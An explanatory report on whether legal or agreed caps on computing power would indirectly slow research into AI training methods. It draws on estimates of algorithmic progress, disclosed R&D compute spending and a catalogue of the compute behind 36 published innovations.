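# Compute caps as an indirect limit on research into AI algorithms

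## Why might a limit on computing power slow research that nobody monitors?

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that a company, laboratory or state may use for artificial intelligence (AI). Such caps usually target the training of very large AI systems, but they could also affect research into better training methods, because researchers test their ideas on the same kind of chips that train the finished systems. If this research needs large experiments, a cap would slow it even where no inspector reads the researchers' code or asks what they are studying. That would matter if governments wanted to restrain AI development, because research is hard to observe and chips are comparatively easy to count.

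### Operations, chips and experiments

Compute means computing power for AI, and there are two ways to measure it. One is the total number of arithmetic operations that a task takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The other is the rate at which a set of chips can perform operations, in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A slower set of chips can perform the same total number of operations if it runs for longer. Barnett (2025) points out in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that research can need a lot of one without needing a lot of the other. Testing a new way of splitting a model across thousands of chips requires thousands of chips, but perhaps only briefly, so the FLOP/s are high and the total FLOP small. Other ideas can be tested only by training whole models, so the total matters for them.

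During training, a model (a large network of adjustable numbers called weights) learns from data. Training begins with pre-training, usually on enormous quantities of text, and continues with post-training, which makes the model more useful or teaches it to reason at length. The final training run produces the weights of a released model. Inference means running a model after training, whether to answer customers or to operate AI agents that do research themselves. Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial runs, in which researchers train models, often small ones, to see whether an idea helps.

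A frontier model is one of the largest or most capable of its time. Such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

### What algorithmic progress means

Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Better filtering of training data is a more modest example, if data counts as part of the method.

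Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. With a gain of 3, a developer can match the old result using a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed three times as much under the old method. Researchers call that larger, hypothetical amount "effective compute". Gains multiply when improvements do not overlap, so adding a second improvement with a gain of 2 would bring the total to 6.

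The effect of a compute cap depends a good deal on whether an algorithmic improvement's gain changes with scale. Scale-invariant improvements give the same gain in small and large models. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement usually grows with training compute, so a small experiment may show little of its value.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. It begins with detectability. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the relevant size class in 2023. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity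 at once. Anyone can count chips and look up their speed.

Finally, very few firms make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of them and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use for AI.

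Algorithms are much harder to control than compute. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties that make an input governable, and rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. Once a researcher has published a method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. As an example, they cite the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Controlling the researchers conflicts with freedom of thought and association, and there is no good measure of talent.

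In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how direct control of AI research might work, with inspectors tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may well keep them out of a classified research programme too. Few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, which helps inspectors because a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Even so, counting chips looks much easier, and a government that already counts them for other reasons would get any resulting slowdown in research with little extra surveillance.

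### How progress erodes a threshold

A government that wants to slow research into algorithms is usually worried that the research will weaken its own rules. Rules on AI often rely on a training threshold, a number of operations above which a developer must report a model or may not train it. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds are a proxy for capability, and they become less reliable as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

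*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which compute needs fall threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Hardware also improves by about 1.3 times a year in operations per dollar, so the cost of training falls even faster. To catch every model of that capability, the regulator has to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible, as Barnett observes.

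*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, the summary of the 2024 report by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, offers a partial reply. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable models in any year will still come from a few actors with a great many chips, and a regulator can watch those actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. The reply addresses dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else, but not capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, however old they are.

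### How fast compute needs fall

Published estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the estimate that most later work cites, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's prediction error is roughly A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if better methods had enlarged every model and dataset. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, close to a threefold reduction each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its data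 end before reasoning models appeared.

A later estimate uses benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that a model's score equals k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how strongly the score depends on compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor is uncertain because they could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's Llama models. It ranges from 4 to 20 depending on which generation is used, and from 1 to 50 when statistical error is included.

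Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, later gave a higher estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho prefers the term "software progress" because he suspects that better data account for much of the gain, and he acknowledges that the evidence is poor.

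The highest figure in the range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours restraint in AI development. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate, for each of several capability levels, how fast the smallest amount of training compute that had reached that level was falling. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using his subjective weights was about 60-fold. His overall estimate is lower, at 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

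Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned Scher's method in the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One objected that nobody should trust the method because the rates for single capability levels varied so widely, from about 2 to about 30,000 in the main results. He also suspected that two inefficient models were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. The critic withdrew that claim, then gave a forecast that implied a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. They therefore disagreed more about the method than about the likely size of the number.

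Part of the spread in the estimates is noise, because developers rarely publish their training compute. The estimates also measure different things. Scher's measures catch-up, the speed at which others reach a known capability with less compute. Developers can catch up by using distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but the main estimate in the 2025 benchmark study excludes distilled models. Recent models may also score well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Nearly all these methods assume that a gain is the same at every scale, which may be wrong.

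The catch-up rate is the relevant one for judging how quickly a threshold erodes. The last column below divides 10,000 chips by the square of each yearly rate. These figures are not a forecast, but they show how much the result depends on which rate is used.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needs | Chips needed after two years, from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | about 1,100 |
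| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability, without distilled models | about 6× | about 280 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, best guess | about 10× | 100 |
| MIRI, 2025, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 16× | about 40 |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 60× | about 3 |

### The argument in four premises

If progress continued at anything like these rates under a cap, the cap would soon need tightening. The hope is that the cap would itself slow the progress. The argument for this needs four premises.

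1. Discovery needs experiments. Researchers cannot work out from theory alone which changes to a training method will help, so they have to train models and compare them.
2. Useful experiments must be large or numerous. Either a trial on a small model reveals too little about a big one, or researchers must try so many ideas that even small trials add up to a great deal of compute.
3. Labour and ingenuity cannot make up for missing experiments. More researchers, or cleverer ones, would not find the same methods with much less compute.
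4. A cap would in fact reduce the compute available for research.

All four premises are matters of degree, and the argument needs each to hold to a fair extent. If a few chips are enough to test most ideas, a compute limit would do little to slow research, even if researchers must test their ideas. Economists would express the premise about labour using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and experiment compute are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute holds research back however many people work on it.

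A cap on a company's total compute may not reduce the compute it uses for research. Suppose a company spends a fifth of its compute on experiments and the rest on final training runs and customers. If a cap halved its total, the company could take the whole cut from training runs and customers and run as many experiments as before. It might even move compute towards research, since better methods would be the only way left to build stronger models under the cap. In his 2025 paper, Barnett accepts that research depends on compute but doubts that caps alone would slow it dramatically.

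### Discovering a method and using one

A cap affects the search for new methods differently from the use of known ones. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 the day before a cap takes effect. Everyone under the cap can then use their allowance to train models that used to take three times as much compute. The cap limits only the size of the runs that use the method. If the method is scale-dependent, that also limits the gain.

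The yearly rates of progress reflect both the discovery of new methods and the use of existing ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, a good part of the measured gain came from growing compute budgets that made old ideas more valuable. If discovery halted, compute needs would still fall for a while, because developers would go on adopting what others had already found. Distillation would also continue, though it mainly helps small models approach the level of the best existing model and does little to push past it.

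### What exactly the law limits

The effect on research also depends on the kind of limit. A limit on single training runs forbids any run above a set number of operations. *The Closing Window* builds its regime around such a limit, but adds separate restrictions on research because the limit alone would let a laboratory run as many smaller experiments as its chips allow.

A FLOP cap limits the total number of operations an actor may use over a period. Barnett's 2025 paper gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP a month, which a government could enforce by allocating cloud computing centrally or by requiring counters on the chips. Every experiment then uses part of the same budget as the actor's other computing.

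A hardware cap limits the chips that an actor may own or use. Barnett's example is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, or five H100s. Running at full speed for a month, five H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly thirteen times the monthly budget in the other example, although in practice chips reach only part of their top speed. A laboratory could therefore run quite large experiments under a hardware cap by letting them take longer, but not experiments that need thousands of chips at once.

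## How much compute has algorithmic research used, and how much did it need?

A compute cap slows research only if it leaves researchers with less than they need. What they use is easier to establish than what they need, because a few companies have disclosed their spending and two research laboratories have opened their records. In the only systematic attempt to estimate need, by Barnett, many of the amounts are so small that a single server could have supplied them within a week.

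### What companies spend

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), which used press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to the reports, OpenAI was spending $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. It was also booking $1 billion for research compute, a cost that it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, and so estimated that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI added them together and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

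Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into a cost. The total for all the final runs was roughly $500 million, a tenth of the spending on R&D compute.

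The other $4.5 billion includes spending on trial runs at various sizes and on basic research. It also includes spending on generating artificial training data and on training models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it is experiment compute in the strict sense. The investor documents contained projections for the last quarter of the year.

Even so, the figures help show whether a company could shield its research from a cap by cutting everything else. On this estimate, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, about two thirds of it on R&D other than final training runs. If a cap had halved the total to $3.4 billion, that R&D spending would have had to fall by about a quarter, even if OpenAI had dropped all its customers and trained no final models. A company that devotes only a small share of its compute to experiments could protect them much more easily.

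Two much smaller companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. The amounts were $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a period of twelve months. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these totals with the cost of training the models that the two companies released, allowing a delay of one quarter between spending and release. They converted operations into dollars with the formula

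cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. They assumed 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, with less for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason. With 25 percent and a price of $2 an hour, for instance, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

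By this method, final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the final runs of the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, but this is too low because the total still includes spending on the research behind them.

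Denain and Wu warn that spending is not a direct measure of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between trials. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs, which took only 10 percent of the money, would account for about 18 percent of the operations. This matters for a FLOP cap, which would count only operations, whereas a hardware cap limits idle chips as well as busy ones.

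Anthropic's public filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 provides a more recent but coarser figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27 percent of that went to serving customers, and at least an estimated 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how the 66 percent is split among the three. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the share of laboratories' R&D spending that goes to experiment compute among the biggest unknowns in the field, and ask companies to publish it.

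### Two laboratories that kept count

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, so its compute use can be measured rather than estimated. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Of these, 6.85 million, or 82.2 percent, went to development. Development here means everything before the final runs, including searches for good training settings, failed runs, experiments with different mixtures of data, and ablations, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip, which the institute used to generate training data.

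Development's share of compute varied widely by stage. It was 68.5 percent in pre-training, where the final runs were also large, and 97.5 percent in mid-training, a shorter phase on carefully chosen data. In every post-training stage it was above 91 percent. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is poorly developed, so they had to run each stage many times to find the right settings. It puts the cost of making the 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, development for the whole family would have cost nearly $14 million.

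Like dollars, GPU-hours include time when chips are idle. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the chips that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for other chips to generate text. Still, the institute's figure is close to the ones Denain and Wu reached for the companies by an entirely different method.

These shares are higher than earlier work suggested. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, so the final run would have taken about 45 percent of the total. One source was Meta's OPT-175B, a 2022 language model whose developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Morrison and colleagues had found that development took about half of the compute for an earlier set of models. They attribute the increase to a larger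 number of training stages, since a laboratory that only does pre-training has one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

Kyutai, a privately funded laboratory in Paris, went further and shared the logs of individual runs. Its model Moshi, which holds spoken conversations in real time, took nine months and about 3 million GPU-hours to develop. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,534 runs behind Moshi's most novel parts by purpose. Training the final models took less than 4 percent of these runs' compute, debugging took 4 percent, failed runs took 10 percent, and the ablations and safety analyses reported in Kyutai's paper took 11 percent. The remaining 71 percent went to designing and tuning the model, including approaches that Kyutai abandoned.

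Kyutai built Moshi, an unusually original speech model, on a fairly conventional text model. The same records show that the final run took 15.5 percent of the compute for the text model, but only about 2.5 percent for the speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a lack of earlier research on speech models of this kind. Developers of text models can rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from small ones, whereas Kyutai had to do more of its testing of the speech model at full size.

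| Developer | Share of final runs | Unit | What else the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI) | about 10% | dollars | experiments, data generation, unreleased models |
| MiniMax (Denain and Wu) | 22.6% | dollars | the same |
| Z.ai (Denain and Wu) | 12.3% | dollars, rented compute only | the same |
| Olmo 3 (Morrison and colleagues) | 17.8% | GPU-hours | tuning, data mixtures, ablations, failed runs; no data generation |
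| Moshi (López-Rauhut and colleagues) | under 4% | GPU-hours | design, tuning, debugging, failed runs, published ablations |

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

These figures describe how laboratories use the compute they have. Barnett instead asked how much compute particular discoveries had taken. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were among the best open models when they were released and whose developers described their training in detail. From the reports on these models and their direct predecessors, he listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had actually used, rather than ideas that were only widely cited.

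For each innovation, he made two estimates from the paper that introduced it. The first is the total number of operations used to train all the models in the paper. The second is the combined top speed of the chips the researchers used. For the transformer, he counted every model in the 2017 paper, including the variants that tested single design choices, and arrived at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The models all ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together could perform about 85 trillion FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

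Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Nearly all of these rearrange a calculation without changing its mathematical result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Testing them at full size can still take many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory needs among many chips, took hardly any operations but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting up a model, used the equivalent of about 480.

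Among the other 27 innovations, the operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Both rates exceed the yearly 1.3-fold gain in computing per dollar, so cheaper computing alone doesn't explain the growth. Dividing 2.53 by 1.3 suggests that the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled every year.

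### Which discoveries would have fitted under a cap?

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. He found that even a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A hardware cap of eight H100s, or one standard server, would also have ruled out about half. He therefore doubts that caps alone would slow research dramatically. He also infers in passing that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

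These quantities are easier to grasp as the time one such server would need to repeat the experiments. An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so eight of them running at 40 percent of that speed perform 8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, the transformer paper's 4 × 10¹⁹ operations would take 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. The table gives the same calculation for other entries in Barnett's appendix. The calculation ignores memory limits, which would make some of the larger experiments slower or impossible on so few chips.

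| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP in the paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into reusable fragments of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data around | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
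| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Reduces the memory that a running model needs | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Show how to divide compute between model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses what a model stores about earlier text | 1.6 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4 years |

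The first four innovations would have fitted under a cap at GPT-2's level, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the last three would not. The three that exceed the cap are recent, which matches the pattern in the appendix. Of the 15 innovations there that date from before 2022, 13 fall under the cap, compared with four of the seven from 2022 and four of the six from 2023. None of the eight from 2024 does, and seven of them used more than 30 times the cap. The claim that half the innovations would have been possible under the cap is true of the whole list, which goes back to 2014, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a cap introduced today.

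Barnett projects that, if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware will be equal to about 1,000 H100s. That much compute would take 1,000 H100s about a month and eight H100s almost ten years. He accepts that caps at the projected levels might slow progress, and notes that they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The trends may not continue, and the hardware trend is especially doubtful because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, the latest from November 2023.

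The gap in the hardware data also weakens the result for the eight-chip cap. Of the 23 innovations with known hardware, 14 fit under the cap, counting one borderline case, but none of the 23 is from 2024. Five of the innovations that exceeded the cap are among the nine that needed negligible FLOP, so a hardware cap would have stopped some research that a FLOP cap would have allowed. Most of that loss might not matter much under the hardware cap, because four of the five are methods for spreading a model over many chips, which are less useful to a developer who may own only eight. A developer under the cap would want the fifth, ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the work to a server's ordinary processor and memory so that a few chips can train a larger model.

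Barnett's analysis also fits some kinds of cap better than others, because it compares each cap level with the total compute of all runs in a paper. A law that limited each run to GPT-2's compute would be looser than one that limited the total, since most papers report many runs. Under a monthly cap of 10²¹ FLOP, a laboratory could repeat the transformer experiments 25 times in the first month, but it would need 32 years' worth of compute to repeat those on multi-token prediction.

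### What the count leaves out

Barnett notes that the compute reported in a published paper is a lower bound on what the research used. Researchers seldom report failed trials or the preliminary work they used to decide which experiments were worth publishing. Moshi gives a rough idea of how much compute such work might add. Kyutai's published ablations and safety analyses took 11 percent of the project's compute and the final training runs almost 4 percent, so the whole project used about seven times as much as readers could have added up from the paper. If every innovation in Barnett's catalogue had needed seven times its published compute, 15 of the 36 would still have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, compared with 21 on the published figures. The factor of seven is only an illustration, since it comes from one unusual project that produced a complete model, and the ratio for a single idea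 could be much lower or higher.

Another omission is validation at scale. A first paper may show that a method works on small models, but somebody then has to find out whether it works on big ones. The catalogue contains both steps for a few methods. The 2022 paper on fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete gaps in a text, used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check the method for itself. For multi-token prediction, the original paper used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and DeepSeek's own version used 1.7 × 10²³. In both cases, the two steps used the same amount of compute to within a factor of about two. But both first papers used a lot of compute, and an idea first tested with little, such as the transformer, can require follow-up work that uses thousands of times more compute than the original experiments.

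A paper's compute total also leaves out the earlier research it builds on. Rotary position embedding, a way of encoding each word's position in a text, took about 10²⁰ FLOP in 2021. Two years later, an adjustment that made it work on longer texts took 10²² FLOP, and it depended on the original method. A cap that allowed the first but not the second would have stopped this chain of research there, at least for a while. With many such chains, counting innovations one at a time understates a cap's effect.

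The catalogue covers no closed models, so it misses any innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret. These companies work at the largest scale, and their innovations may have needed more compute. The catalogue also leaves out post-training. Barnett suggests that post-training experiments may need less compute, because post-training itself has generally used much less than pre-training, though he doubts that this will last. Post-training already seems to be a substantial part of development compute, since it took about a quarter of the institute's development GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 records.

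Another problem is that the catalogue counts every innovation equally, whether it is the transformer or a minor improvement to the handling of text. A cap that blocked half the innovations would block more than half the progress if the largest gains took the most compute to find, and less than half if they took the least.

Finally, an innovation that remains possible under a cap may still take longer to find. Twelve innovations used a measurable amount of compute below the GPT-2 level, and their published experiments total only 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. One server with eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four weeks, but it would be repeating experiments already known to be worth doing. If each success had come with a hundred failures of the same size, a number chosen only for illustration, the server would have needed more than seven years. Nobody has measured the true number of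 failures across the field. However, if a cap applies to each laboratory separately, thousands of laboratories could each run such a server and search in parallel.

### Could researchers have managed with less?

However, there is a good argument that the published figures also overstate how much compute the discoveries required, because they come from a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of it. Barnett finds that researchers with more hardware also used more operations, as one would expect if people use whatever they have. Under a cap, researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and let their chips run for longer. They might also turn to different questions and look for methods that take little compute to develop and that help small systems most.

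The Kyutai records show where some of the savings might come from. López-Rauhut and colleagues think most ablations could use smaller models, smaller datasets or much shorter runs. Kyutai did most of its published ablations and safety analyses after training the final model, and used about three times as much compute on them as on the final training. Some of that compute was used to convince readers and reviewers rather than to find the method.

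The figures in Barnett's appendix partly show how far such savings would go. Twenty-one innovations used less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eleven used more than 6.5 × 10²², and only four fall in between. Under a cap at GPT-2's level, researchers who used their compute ten times more efficiently would have gained only those four. To reach any of the eleven, they would have had to manage with about a thirtieth of the compute in the original papers, and with about a two-hundredth for the one that used the most. Most of the recent innovations are among the eleven. Savings that large may be possible for some of them, but only if results from much smaller models hold in larger ones.

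Because of the same gap, the exact level of a cap hardly matters over a wide range. Raising it thirtyfold, from 2 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, would allow four more innovations, and a further increase of a little over threefold, to 2 × 10²³, would allow ten more.

### How heavy spending and small needs can both be true

The two bodies of evidence look hard to reconcile. The original papers on the 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That much compute costs a little over $3 million with Denain and Wu's conversion, at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, while OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in one year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. At 40 percent of top speed, the 2024 fleet could have done all the computation for the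 36 innovations in less than three hours.

Part of the explanation is that much of the companies' development spending goes to fitting known methods together in a particular model. Developers have to choose the data mixture and many training settings, and the right choices change from one model to the next. For Olmo 3, pre-training and the work on data mixtures took about three quarters of the development compute. Barnett's catalogue contains little of this work, because a good data mixture for one model is seldom an innovation that other developers adopt by name. Yet a good mixture can make a model considerably better for the same compute, so it counts towards measured algorithmic progress. A cap that restricted this work would slow progress in a way that the catalogue would not show.

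Search accounts for another part of the difference, because a company uses compute on every idea it tries, while the catalogue records only the successful ideas that others adopted. The catalogue also combines ten years of successes from many organisations, whereas each company runs its own trials and often repeats what its competitors have done in secret.

The companies also spent this much because they could afford to. A laboratory with 400,000 chips will find uses for them, but it probably learns much less from the last billion dollars' worth of experiments than from the first. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much progress would be lost with a smaller budget. If returns diminish quickly, a company might lose half its experiments but only a small fraction of its discoveries.

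Compute can be spread very unevenly over experiments. In the Moshi records, 42 percent of the runs took less than one GPU-day each and together used almost none of the compute, while 13 percent of the runs used 89 percent of it. Similarly, seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list account for nearly four fifths of the operations. In both cases, counting the pieces of research gives a different impression from adding up their compute, and a cap would fall mainly on a few very large items.

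At Kyutai, the 19 largest of 3,534 runs used 30 percent of the compute. With 30 percent less compute, Kyutai could in principle have done all the other 3,515. Whether it would still have found a working design depends on what it learned from those 19 runs that it could not have learned from smaller ones. Few results from small experiments were available to guide its work on this kind of model.

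## Do the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale?

If the best algorithmic improvements help large models most, a compute cap makes them less valuable and may also keep researchers from noticing them. If every improvement helped small and large models equally, a laboratory under a cap would lose little by giving up its largest experiments, because it could test ideas on small models and get the full gain in any model the cap allowed. Two research groups, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one at the University of Chicago, have studied this question in language models, and both conclude that the largest gains depend on scale. In both cases, though, much of the evidence concerns a single innovation, the transformer.

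### A gain that changes with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of training compute C, instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). For a scale-dependent improvement, f(C) might be 2 for a small model and 100 for a large one, so a gain is hard to interpret without the scale at which it was measured.

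One cause of such growth is a difference in scaling exponents. Developers judge the training of a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some of the loss is irreducible, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest typically falls as a power of compute. Suppose that the reducible loss is aC^−α under the old method and bC^−β under the new one. To match an old model trained with compute C, a developer using the new method needs an amount C′ for which bC′^−β = aC^−α. Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives

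f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute. The gain can also start below 1, and then the new method is worse than the old one in small models and better in large ones.

### What the MIT experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million weights. They swapped one component at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level all of them could reach. No single change halved the compute needed. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave 1.67, rotary position embedding gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple operation applied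 throughout the network) gave 1.17. Altering the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, changed the compute needed by less than 5 percent.

The gains also overlapped. Before the transformer, most language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains suggests that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55 but the measured gain was 1.33. This is probably because the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part does more harm there than in its original design. Multiplying published gains therefore overstates what a laboratory would get from adopting them all. The measured figures are rough. When Gundlach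 and colleagues used individual training curves instead of fitted ones, 7.9 became 5.9 and 1.33 became 2.7.

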